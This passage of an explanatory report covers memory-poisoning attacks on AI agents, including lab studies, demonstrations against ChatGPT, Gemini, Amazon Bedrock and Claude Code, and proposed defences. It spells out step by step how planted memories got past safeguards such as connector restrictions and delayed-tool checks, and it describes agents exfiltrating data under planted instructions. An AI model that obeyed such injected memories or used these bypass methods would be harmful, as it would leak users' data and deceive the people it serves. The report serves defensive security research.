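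Summarising can remove an attacker's text, but attackers can adapt. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems by appending a malicious instruction to one tool result and then running the agent through further tasks. Four of the systems retained at least part of the instruction in at least about 98 percent of runs. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract separate facts, did so in 60.75 percent. When another model revised the instruction for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs, Mem0's rate rose to 77.42 percent. One of the papers named *MemPoison* (2026) describes another adaptation, in which the attack disguises its trigger as a name because language models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite text.

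### Getting it recalled

Whether an agent recalls a false memory it has saved depends largely on the subject of the next request. Pulipaka and colleagues planted 200 memories about actions and tested half with related requests and half with unrelated ones. The recall rate was 94 to 98 percent for related requests, depending on the model, and 13 to 18 percent for unrelated ones. For memories about behaviour, it was 90 to 95 percent for related requests and 3 to 8 percent for unrelated ones. An attacker can exploit this by wording the memory to resemble questions the user is likely to ask.

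Legitimate memories can take a planted memory's place in the model's input. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a medical-records agent to test whether this weakens the attack. They consider the original conditions idealised, because an agent with little in its memory has few alternatives to the attacker's records. When the memory started empty, GPT-4o-mini used the wrong patient's number 62 percent of the time. After they added six legitimate records, two of them about the patient in question, the attack's success rate fell to 6.67 percent, and the malicious record reached the model's input only 26.67 percent of the time.

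The agent chose records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The malicious records contained a second patient number, which made them less similar to the clinician's question than legitimate records about the same patient. Doubling the number of attack queries made little difference. But when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose again to 38 percent, because the larger set could include less similar records.

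Sunil and colleagues expect attacks to be much harder in a hospital with millions of records, but that probably depends on how many of the records concern the same patient. When a patient is newly admitted and nobody has asked the agent about them, the agent is close to the empty-memory condition. The experiment also used only one pair of patients, one question and two small models, so it shows that earlier records can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds, but it doesn't provide a success rate for real hospitals.

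*MemoryDojo* confirms the effect on a larger scale. Its 155 sequences of tasks involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In 31 of them, the agent first stored about 50 harmless conversations, and recall of the planted instruction fell in all five memory systems. Letta had been the most vulnerable system in an earlier test that started with an empty memory. With the harmless conversations stored, its recall of the instruction dropped from 55.66 to 7.94 percent of later tasks, and the agent never acted on it.

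Letta's results also show the effect of automatic loading. Letta keeps a block of core memory that the agent receives with every task. In long sequences that began with an empty memory, attacks on the other four systems became less frequent over time, while Letta's rate stayed at about 15 percent even after more than 30 tasks. With 50 earlier conversations in memory, the instruction seems to have seldom entered the core block. Automatic loading therefore gives whatever enters the loaded part much more weight than the rest of memory.

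Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each conversation, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. One attack in the study by Dash and colleagues planted an instruction that took effect once the user gave an ordinary sign of agreement. The two agents saved the instruction at similar rates, 67.89 percent for OpenClaw and 76.00 percent for Hermes. When saved, it changed later behaviour in 13.79 percent of cases for OpenClaw and 92.76 percent for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each of the five attack types that both agents support, then averaging the results, gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 44 percent for Hermes. Automatic loading accounts for much of that gap, and Hermes's more permissive rule for writing memories accounts for some of it.

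Storage format affects recall because a system may store something and never return it. Graphiti, one of the five systems in *MemoryDojo*, keeps the full text of each task but answers searches with short statements about how people and things are related. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, it had stored the malicious instruction word for word, but the statements it returned left the instruction out. Memora, by contrast, can return a malicious instruction that the search did not match, because it follows links from a harmless fact to the full record of the task behind it. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern across three formats. Agents that stored text in intact pieces were the most vulnerable, those that stored summarised notes were somewhat less so, and those that stored separate facts were less vulnerable still.

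An attacker who divides false content among several memories needs the system to recall all of them, which is less likely than recalling one. If the system recalls each of three fragments independently with probability 0.8, it recalls all three with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. Systems tend to recall related fragments together, so the true probability is often higher. In tests by Gao and colleagues, divided attacks corrupted 51.73 percent of answers, compared with 45.37 percent for attacks that used a single, openly harmful record. They attribute the modest difference to the need to recall several fragments at once. *DriftGuard* (2026) lists another such attack, MemCollusion, which also combines fragments that look innocent individually.

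### Acting on what comes back

High recall does not guarantee a successful attack. When Yang and colleagues paired Letta with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent received the malicious instruction in 100 percent of later tasks but acted on it in only 15.09 percent. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta supplied the instruction in 72.21 percent of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 64.06 percent of those. The attack therefore succeeded in 46.26 percent of all later tasks (0.7221 × 0.6406), which made the second pairing more dangerous despite its lower recall. The calculation needs no separate factor for whether the instruction was stored, because Yang and colleagues count recall over all later tasks, including those in runs where the system never stored it. Their reported overall rate is also 46.26 percent, which means that they recorded no successful attack on a task in which the memory system had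 not returned the instruction.

The wording of a planted memory also affects whether the agent acts on it. Before Yang and colleagues revised the instruction for Letta, GPT-5.6-Luna acted on it in 23.59 percent of the tasks where it appeared. The revision raised this to 64.06 percent, while recall rose by only about seven percentage points. An attacker can therefore gain more by making a memory persuasive than by making it easy to find.

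Models are more likely to act on a planted memory when it relates to the user's request. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models acted on 60 to 89 percent of recalled memories about actions when the request was related, and on 6 to 17 percent when it was not. For memories about behaviour, the ranges were 42 to 85 percent and 0 to 6 percent. They conclude from the transcripts that the most effective memories resemble useful background, such as a preference or a step in the user's usual workflow. The agent can then follow the attacker's memory while appearing to do what the user asked.

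In tests by Gao and colleagues, conditional memories corrupted the largest share of answers, 76.72 percent. These memories contain a request that applies only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report. To check that the planted records were responsible, Gao and colleagues removed them from what the memory system had returned, kept everything else the same and ran the model again. With the records removed, 92.2 percent of the corrupted answers became correct for conditional memories, 95.7 percent for single records and 88.9 percent for divided ones.

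A planted memory that rarely succeeds on any one task can still succeed at least once in many runs, because each later task gives it another chance. If it succeeds on each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 50 earlier conversations, the attack on Memora succeeded on 5.32 percent of later tasks. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in about 59 percent of runs, given the lengths of the task sequences in the test. The attack succeeded at least once in 45.16 percent of runs, fewer than predicted because successes clustered in certain runs.

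The clustering was stronger in Letta with GPT-5.6-Luna, where the attack succeeded on 46.26 percent of tasks. If those successes had been independent, about 95 percent of runs would have had at least one, but only 50.54 percent did. This suggests that the attack succeeded on most later tasks in about half the runs and on none in the rest.

### Why the delay removes evidence

An investigator checking the log from the day the memory was planted would see that the agent read a page and saved a note, as agents with memory are supposed to do. The log from weeks later would show the agent retrieving a relevant note and using it, which is also normal. The only link between the two conversations may be a sentence in the agent's own words. Someone who reads only the later log could reasonably conclude that the model made a mistake.

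Testers face the same problem if they stop too early. In 25.81 percent of runs with GPT-5.6-Luna and Letta, the agent carried out the revised instruction in the same conversation where it first read it. A test that ended with that conversation would have passed about three-quarters of the runs, but the attack later affected about half of all runs.

Hadis Karimipour and a colleague at the University of Calgary examined this pattern over time in 2,614 simulated trajectories, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The study covered four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, rewriting of the agent's policies, hidden triggers and slow drift. Hidden triggers and slow drift could pass evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. The article is one researcher's own account for general readers,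 so it is better evidence for the pattern than for any particular rate.

Copying can further obscure where an instruction came from. When an agent acts on a false memory, the harness may record the completed task as a new memory, which contains the attacker's instruction as part of the agent's own history. In the runs that used the revised instruction with GPT-5.6-Luna and Letta, 52.93 percent of the tasks that recalled the instruction recalled it from both the original entry and a later one. Deleting only the entry from the attacker's page would have left those later entries in place.

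Some set-ups leave a trace of the attack. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that call a visible memory tool to look up where to send something. For an attack to succeed, the agent has to call that tool before the one that sends email, and Leong proposes this order of calls as a sign of poisoning. The sign is absent when the harness loads memory automatically, as Hermes does, because there is no call to observe. An assistant that legitimately looks up a colleague's address before writing to her might also produce the same order, so the value of this sign as evidence depends on what the agent normally does.

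### Why the studies' rates cannot be ranked

The headline rates range from almost zero to over 75 percent, but they answer different questions.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Own queries to an agent with shared memory | Victims' queries that lead to the attacker's chosen reasoning | 76.8% on average |
| Sunil and colleagues | The same | The same, with six legitimate records already in memory | 6.67% for GPT-4o-mini, 0% for Llama-3.1-8B |
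| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document the user shows to the assistant | Related requests for action, with all three stages combined | 3.0–66.0% across models |
| Dash and colleagues | Outside content | Changed behaviour in a later conversation, after successful writes only | 17.40% for OpenClaw, 64.70% for Hermes |
| Gao and colleagues | A user message, tool result or agent message | Answers that match the attacker's target, to questions chosen to bring up the memory | 54.67–66.87% across models |
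| Yang and colleagues | One tool result | All later tasks in the same field of work, with the revised instruction | 0.28–48.66% across pairings |

The studies also use the same words for different measurements. Dong and colleagues use "injection success" to mean that a malicious record got into memory. Sunil and colleagues use it for GPT-4o-mini to mean that the record reached the model's input, which is recall. For Llama, they describe the corresponding figure as acceptance into memory. Dash and colleagues count a change in the agent's behaviour as "retrieval success", which combines recall and action. The introduction to *Hidden in Memory* gives 60 to 89 percent as the rate of recall, but the paper's results show that it is the rate of action after recall.

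Two of the studies used OpenClaw, but comparing their results directly would be misleading. The 17.40 percent that Dash and colleagues report for OpenClaw includes cases where the agent never searched its memory. Pulipaka and colleagues, who used OpenClaw to test agent actions, report that 60 to 89 percent of memories took effect, but they counted only cases in which the memory was already in the model's input. The studies also used different models, attack texts and later requests, so the figures do not show which study found the more dangerous attack.

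Any of these rates could change with different later requests. Gao and colleagues asked questions designed to bring up the planted memory, while Yang and colleagues had the agent do tasks that often had little to do with it. The rate for the travel assistant could depend on how often employees ask about emergency bookings, which no benchmark can measure for a particular company.

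## Memory attacks on assistants in public use

Laboratory rates don't show how often people attack the assistants that the public uses, or whether those attacks succeed. A researcher's demonstration on a real product shows that an attack worked on at least one version of it. An attempt in ordinary traffic shows that someone outside research wanted to influence an assistant's memory, but only a confirmed case of harm shows that an attack reached a victim and worked.

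### Safeguards in ChatGPT and Gemini

In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to plant spyware in ChatGPT's memory. He describes the attack, which targeted the ChatGPT app for Mac, in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. When the user asked ChatGPT to read the page, the attacker's text made it save an instruction to memory. In every later conversation, that instruction made ChatGPT send the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker's server by including them in the address of an invisible image it loaded from there.

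OpenAI had known since April 2023 that images could carry data out in this way. In December 2023 it added a check on addresses, but only in the web version. When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories, OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security one. He sent a demonstration of the whole attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. The fix stopped data from leaving through images, but Rehberger notes that a website could still make ChatGPT save arbitrary memories. It would not have stopped a false recommendation like the one for ABC Travel Support, which doesn't need to send data out.

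OpenAI had added two safeguards around memory by the time security company Radware tested ChatGPT in 2025. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, the feature that links it to services such as Gmail, it couldn't use its memory in the same chat. It also couldn't open web addresses that an attacker had placed in memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes a gap between them: ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. The attack exploited that order:

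1. The user shared a file with ChatGPT, and text in the file made ChatGPT save two lasting rules to memory.
2. One rule told ChatGPT to open a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The other told it to save any sensitive information the user shared.
3. In later chats, ChatGPT read the rules, opened the email through its connector and sent data to the attacker before answering the user. The attacker's web addresses were in the email, so the ban on opening addresses from memory didn't apply.

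OpenAI's restriction on connectors was a stateful check, because it depended on what ChatGPT had already done in the chat. It failed because it covered only one order of events. The attacker could presumably also change the instructions by sending a new email, without touching the memory again.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 and says OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, but doesn't describe what OpenAI changed. The attack also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice, and blocking outgoing data would not prevent that.

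Google's safeguard in Gemini also depended on timing. Gemini generally would not use sensitive tools, apparently including its memory tool, while processing untrusted content. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger got past this with a document that made Gemini add a condition to its summary. If the user gave an ordinary reply, such as "yes", Gemini was to save certain facts. When the user replied, Gemini treated the reply as a request to save them. The false facts, including that the user was 102 years old, persisted into later conversations.

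Rehberger reported this to Google in December 2024. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low, and left open whether the product team would fix it. Gemini showed a notice with a link to the saved entries when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have caught the attack. Rehberger answers that the effect on an individual user could still be significant. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards also has an entry on the demonstration, *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), but the entry describes research, not an attack on an unsuspecting user.

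### When other software writes the memory

When a developer turns on memory in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, a language model summarises each conversation after it ends, without the agent having to decide to save anything. The harness then adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later conversations. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on this service for *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), which resembles Faizan's hypothetical scenario but uses a working model. The victim gave the assistant a link to a page about national parks that contained hidden instructions aimed at the summariser. The assistant answered normally, but after the conversation the summariser copied the instructions into memory under an invented heading. Amazon's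 default template includes an instruction for the summariser never to forget any detail, which probably helped the attacker. When the victim booked a trip several days later, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server, using its tool for reading web pages.

Unit 42 had left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filters, switched off. Amazon replied that the filter for prompt attacks gives effective protection. Unit 42 accepts that this filter, together with another check that screens the user's input, can stop the attack it demonstrated, but it reports no test with either switched on. The input check may not have helped much, because the user only asked the assistant to read a link. Unit 42 says the attack doesn't reveal a vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and it reports no change to the service, so each developer still has to turn the protection on.

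The same is true of a weakness that Unit 42 found in another Amazon service in April 2026, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*. The starter kit for Bedrock AgentCore automatically created permissions that let any agent read and alter every other agent's memory. Amazon responded that nobody should use those permissions in a production system.

Cisco's MemoryTrap attack used an ordinary program to write to Claude Code's memory. In Cisco's scenario, a user asks the agent to set up a downloaded project and agrees when it offers to install the software packages the project needs. One package runs the attacker's code during installation. The code overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer and changes a global setting so that the attacker's text enters the context with each prompt. It also makes Claude Code turn automatic memory back on at every launch, in case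 the user had disabled it. In Cisco's test, the poisoned agent advised the user to store a secret key in the project's source code and gave no security warning.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model. Memory files therefore no longer carry the same authority, but an installed package can still edit them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the computer, including any program running under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

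Anthropic has a good argument for its position. Code with that much access could steal files or tamper with other programs, so an attacker who already has it may gain little from the agent's memory. But the altered memory can survive after the user deletes the project, and few people would think to check the agent's notes for damage. One of Cisco's researchers, writing in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, calls Anthropic's change the right fix for the path Cisco found, but asks how many other tools still treat their stored context as trusted. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler warns that a poisoned memory could also spread between users and subagents, though Cisco's post does not demonstrate this.

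An attacker may be able to plant memories in an assistant without running any code on the victim's computer. *ChatGPT Tainted Memories* (Paz, 2025) reports that the browser security company LayerX wrote to ChatGPT's memory through a forged web request. When a victim who was logged in to ChatGPT clicked a link to a malicious page, the page made their browser send the request with their login. A filter on the pages ChatGPT reads would not have caught the attack, because ChatGPT never read the page. LayerX reported the problem to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, so outsiders can't check its more serious claim that the planted memories could let an attacker run code on the victim's systems.

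Researchers keep finding more memory attacks. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including persistence. *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (Antipov, 2026) describes MEMGHOST, an attack on OpenClaw's memory that needs only one email.

### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of attempted memory attacks outside research comes from a February 2026 Microsoft report on companies that try to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts (the report's summary says "over 50") from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services.

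The prefilled prompt in each link typically told the assistant to summarise an article and to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts added complete marketing copy, including product features. On websites, the links sat behind buttons that offered to summarise the page with AI. A user who clicked one got the summary she wanted and had little reason to notice the instruction to remember the company.

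Such a prompt arrives in the box where users type their own requests, so a safeguard that gives less weight to outside content may treat it as the user's instruction. In Rehberger's and Unit 42's demonstrations, by contrast, the text came from a document or web page, and the harness could at least have labelled it as outside content.

All the senders were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a code package called CiteMET and website plugins. Their makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory. Microsoft compares the practice to adware and to the manipulation of search rankings. It also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a website may also trust comments that strangers post there, though it gives no example of this happening.

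Microsoft's figures don't show how many people these prompts affected. The report counts fifty distinct prompts, but not emails, recipients, clicks, saved memories or changed recommendations. Microsoft could probably have counted some of the clicks, since the report includes a search customers can run to find users who clicked such links. The report shows an assistant saving a planted entry, but in an illustration with a fictional website. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant. The report's warning that "your AI assistant may already be compromised" therefore goes further than its evidence.

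The count of prompts may also be too low. A review of email misses links that appear only on websites. The searches that Microsoft recommends look for words such as "remember" and "trusted", so they would miss a prompt that avoided those words. If the researchers found their 50 examples in the same way, every prompt contained such wording partly because they searched for it. Criminals have more reason than advertisers to disguise their wording, so their absence from the sample doesn't show that they aren't attempting these attacks.

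### What is known about real attackers

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat memory poisoning as one step in a longer attack. They use the word promptware for text, images or audio that make an application's language model carry out malicious actions, much as malware does on a computer. They divide such attacks into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker's instructions enter the context through prompt injection.
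2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do something that its training or its developer's rules forbid.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected prompt gathers information. In conventional hacking, attackers usually do this before they get in.
4. Persistence: the attacker poisons the agent's memory or another store from which it retrieves text.
5. Command and control: the attacker directs the compromised application from outside.
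6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other applications, agents, devices or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, makes an unauthorised payment or achieves some other goal.

Attackers can skip or combine stages. ZombieAgent, for example, used ChatGPT's memory for persistence, and attackers could use the email that ChatGPT opened each time for command and control.

Brodt and colleagues examined 36 prominent studies and incidents. They report in their abstract that at least 21 attacks went through four or more stages, but in their introduction they give the number as at least 15. Neither number measures how often attacks reach memory, because an attack can go through four stages without storing anything. The sample also combines research with real incidents and includes only prominent cases, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of real attacks. Brodt and colleagues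 also find that attacks grew from three stages to five over three years, but this could be due to more ambitious researchers as much as more capable criminals.

If criminals do use memory poisoning less than advertisers, one plausible reason is that ordinary prompt injection can work immediately, while a planted memory has no effect until someone asks a relevant question. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, as saying that this may take weeks.

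None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost money or data because of a poisoned memory. That is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most crimes, because the delay between the poisoning and the harm can hide the cause from the victim. An employee who paid ABC Travel Support for a worthless booking would probably complain about a dishonest travel agency, and neither she nor her employer would have an obvious reason to check the assistant's memory.

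## Protections for persistent memory

The fixes that followed the public demonstrations often still let an attacker store a false memory. Researchers have proposed protections for the memory itself, which act when the agent writes an entry, while it is in storage, when the agent recalls it, or when the agent acts on it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) finds more work on recall than on any other stage. Protection at each stage has a drawback. When the agent writes an entry, the harness still has the original source but can't determine how the agent will use the entry. When the agent acts on the entry, its use is clear, but the record of the source may be gone.

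### Filters at writing

A write filter examines a proposed memory entry and stores, edits or rejects it. *MemPoison* compared 12 defences on the same attacks. Ten act when the agent writes an entry, one acts when it recalls an entry, and one combines both approaches.

The best of the simple filters checks each new entry for conflict with trusted memories already in the store. It calculates a risk score:

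risk = 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*

Here *a* measures how many words the entry shares with a trusted memory, *s* measures mismatches in details such as email and web addresses, and *u* indicates whether the entry contains words such as "replace" or "switch". The filter rejects an entry that scores above 0.58. Suppose the travel assistant's memory already names the employer's booking agency and its address. A new entry that tells the assistant to switch to ABC Travel Support, at a different address, might score 0.5 for *a* and 1 for both *s* and *u*. The total is 0.775, so the filter rejects the entry, and it would do so even if the employer really had changed agencies. If the memory contains nothing about booking agencies, the claim about ABC doesn't contradict anything. An entry that shares no words with a trusted memory scores only 0.55 even when *s* and *u* are both 1, so the filter accepts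 it.

The table gives results for eight of the defences, averaged over ten models. The second column shows the share of correct answers without an attack. The remaining columns show the share of answers that matched the attacker's target.

| Defence | Correct without attack | Corrupted, all attacks | Single false record | Divided among records | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.40% | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
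| Lower weight for less trusted sources | 93.98% | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 94.02% | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
| Conflict check | 93.71% | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| The three above combined | 93.77% | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |
| Language model as judge | 93.81% | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| PromptGuard, an injection classifier | 93.27% | 27.65% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% |
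| Cleaning entries before storage | 92.98% | 27.27% | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% |
| Filter for improbable text | 61.28% | 58.64% | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% |

The other four defences left between 27 and 31 percent of answers corrupted. The filter for improbable text did badly in both respects, because language models assign low probability to genuine work notes full of addresses and code, but not to fluent lies. Conditional memories were the hardest for most of the defences to stop, because an instruction about next month's report, for example, looks harmless until someone asks for the report.

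The combined defence appears to reduce accuracy by only 0.63 percentage points, but the test couldn't detect whether the conflict check and the filter for unusual entries reject legitimate new information. When nobody attacked, the memory contained only background records, which both filters let in without examining them. For filters with an adjustable threshold, Gao and colleagues aimed to keep 85 percent of legitimate memories in a calibration set, so they accepted losing about one in seven.

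A separate control rejected every new entry, true or false. This reduced corrupted answers to 3.70 percent, but when the correct answer depended on a legitimate update, the models got only 2.20 percent right.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) measured this trade-off. A language model scored memories for maliciousness from 0 to 100, and Louck varied the score at which the defence blocked an action. The attacks disguised the origin of their text, for example by getting the agent to summarise it. At a threshold of 5, only 3.7 percent of attacks succeeded, but the defence allowed only a third of legitimate actions. At 75, it allowed all legitimate actions, but 25.9 percent of attacks succeeded. The exact rates are uncertain because the test covered only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate cases on three models, but no threshold came close to separating attacks from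 legitimate actions.

The harness could instead limit which sources it saves to memory. If it stored only what the user said, the hidden text on the travel page would never become a note, but the assistant would also forget the useful facts it found while browsing. Asking the user to confirm each entry would keep more of those facts, but a user shown "ABC Travel Support handles emergency bookings" in March would have little reason to doubt or check it.

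### Signatures, provenance and expiry in storage

A digital signature on an entry proves that someone with a particular secret key signed that exact text. It would expose the kind of tampering Cisco demonstrated, in which an installed package overwrote Claude Code's memory files, as long as the package couldn't use the key. It would not expose the false note in the travel scenario, because the assistant wrote that note itself and the signature would be valid. A signed entry from the employer's supplier list proves only that it came from the list, and somebody may have added a fraudulent company there.

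*MemLineage* (2026) adds provenance by signing each entry together with a trust label and recording which earlier entries the agent derived it from. This matters most when an agent summarises. Suppose the assistant reads ten travel pages and writes a paragraph of advice that includes the claim about ABC. The paragraph is a genuine summary in the assistant's own words, so without its history nobody can distinguish it from a summary of trustworthy pages. If the harness records only that the assistant wrote it, the stranger's claim is given the same trust as the assistant's own writing.

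The source weighting in *MemPoison* multiplies an entry's relevance by 0.4 if the entry came from a tool and by 0.9 if it is a summary of an episode. One of the tested storage formats builds those summaries partly from tool results, so a false claim from a tool can receive more than twice the weight once it is included in a summary.

The obvious remedy is to give a summary the trust level of its least trusted source, but then a summary of one web page and nine emails from the employer would be entirely untrusted. Storing facts as separate entries, each with its own sources, would preserve more of the trusted information, but it would create more records and keep less of the context that connects the facts.

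Expiry limits how long a false entry can do harm. A 14-day limit would have removed the note about ABC before the employee's flight was cancelled. It would also have removed every useful fact of the same age, and an attacker could plant the note again. Delay alone does little to weaken an attack. In Louck's tests without a defence, attacks succeeded 51 to 61 percent of the time, with zero to eight other conversations between planting and use.

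Removing well-chosen entries can also make an agent more useful. *MemGuard* (2026) stores a quality score with each memory, updates a record of the memory's use and conflicts, and retires stale or contradictory entries. Its agents completed 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points more tasks on WebArena, a test of work on websites, than agents with the strongest rival memory system in the comparison. That result measures ordinary success and gives little evidence of how well the system resists attackers. A planted entry that waits for one particular question could go for months without its score falling. Keeping older versions of entries would help an investigator see when a claim first appeared, which matters for cleaning up after an attack.

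Isolation has a similar drawback. Giving each employee's assistant its own memory stops attacks like MINJA, in which one user poisons examples that another user's request retrieves, but it also prevents employees from benefiting from a colleague's discovery that a hotel has closed. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a compromise, MAPLE-Guard, which checks entries again when they move from private to shared memory. Chu lists the conflict between a rich memory and a clean one among the field's open problems and calls it fundamental.

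### Weighting and comparing memories at recall

When the harness recalls stored entries, it also has the user's request, so it can judge each entry in context. The simplest method is to weight entries by their source. In *MemPoison*, this cut the success rate of attacks split across several entries from 51.73 to 17.04 percent but barely affected attacks that used a single false record. This is probably because the system passed only three entries to the model, so a split attack can fail if one fragment drops in the ranking, while a single record needs only one of the three places.

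The search method also affects security. With Mem0 holding 500 records and GPT-5 answering, conditional attacks corrupted 49.72 percent of answers when the search combined keywords with meaning, and 32.34 percent when it used meaning alone. Searching by meaning alone also improved accuracy when there was no attack. In other designs, a second language model cleans the recalled entries before the agent reads them. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses this method for comparison.

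The best-known defence at this stage compares memories with one another. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, start from the observation that a false memory can look reasonable alone. "Always prioritize urgent-looking emails" is sensible office advice until a fraudulent email arrives marked urgent. Their system works as follows:

1. It retrieves several memories related to the user's request.
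2. For each memory separately, the model explains how that memory bears on the request. The system reduces the explanation to a chain of things and the relations between them.
3. It scores how far each chain departs from the others and drops any memory whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. It stores the rejected chain as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, the system compares the agent's plan with past lessons, and the agent revises the plan if it resembles one.

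Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut the success of direct attacks, in which the attacker can write to the memory, by over 95 percent, and by over 97 percent on an agent for medical records. It cut the success of indirect attacks, which work through ordinary queries and are more realistic for most products, by over 60 percent. Chu's survey describes A-MemGuard as requiring agreement before the system stores an entry. In the original paper, however, the check for agreement happens when the agent recalls entries, and the paper's ICML conference summary also places it just before the agent acts. A-MemGuard therefore doesn't keep false entries out of the store.

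The method depends on genuine memories outnumbering false ones. Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the store is malicious, but the vote includes only the entries that the search returns. Three planted notes make up 0.3 percent of a store of 1,000 entries. If they closely match the request and the search returns five entries, the planted notes are the majority, and the system may discard the genuine ones as anomalies.

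*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack called FARMA, which floods an agent's memory with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus. A-MemGuard fails against it. The same paper proposes SENTINEL, a layered defence that labels entries by origin, tracks where untrusted text spreads and checks for the structure of forged reasoning. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das examine metadata instead, arguing that it reveals coordinated entries even when their text looks normal.

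The opposite problem arises when memory has too few entries to compare. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of how agents form false memories, used an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the comparison when there is only one record, because there is no consensus to compare it with. This may well happen with the travel assistant, since few employees ask about emergency bookings and the note about ABC could be the only one on the subject.

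### Tying authority to origin

Protections can also intervene at the last step, when the agent acts. Louck argues that filters and provenance records both fail when an attacker can change the evidence they rely on. This can happen when the agent summarises the attacker's text, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when several planted entries appear to confirm one another. Louck's system, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), lets the agent read untrusted memories but stops those memories from authorising consequential actions, such as making payments, changing settings or sending data out. "Non-malleable" means that rewriting or repeating an entry can't raise its authority.

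1. Writing. A monitor outside the model labels each entry as coming from the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an untrusted outside source. It goes by the channel through which the text arrived and ignores what the text claims about itself. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may support actions. The agent's own notes may only inform answers, and outside content has no authority at all.

2. Deriving. Anything made from outside content keeps the outside label, however the agent rewords it. The same rule covers tools. If the agent passes a web page's claim to a trusted tool, the tool's output counts as untrusted.

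3. Raising authority. At least two independent trusted sources can confirm the particular value, such as the payee's name. They must have separate identities, separate administrators and no common source of data. Otherwise the user can approve the action. That approval works once, and only for the exact tool, value and amount that the user saw.

4. Acting. Before a consequential action, the monitor picks out the value that matters for security and asks whether an untrusted memory suggested it. If none did, the action goes ahead. If one did, the monitor looks for two confirmations, then for the user's approval, and refuses the action if it finds neither.

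The monitor also records its decisions in a log whose entries depend on one another, which makes later tampering detectable. The log helps auditors but does not block attacks. When Louck removed it, neither attack success nor usefulness changed.

### What the proof assumes

Louck wrote these rules as a formal model and checked them with a program called TLC. The model has three memory slots and at most two conversations, and it requires two confirmations. TLC went through all 3,270 states the model can reach and found none in which an untrusted memory authorised an action without confirmation or approval. It found a violation when memories were not labelled as they were written. It also found one when the decision depended on content or on links that rewriting could break. In that case, the agent stores outside text, paraphrases it and then acts.

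A small model could miss a problem that needs four memories, so Louck also checked that any single step from a safe state, including states the model never reaches, leads to another safe state. A proof by hand extends this to any number of memories and conversations. It is short because the rule for acting is the same as the definition of safety. This makes the proof convincing about the rules, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about the assumptions.

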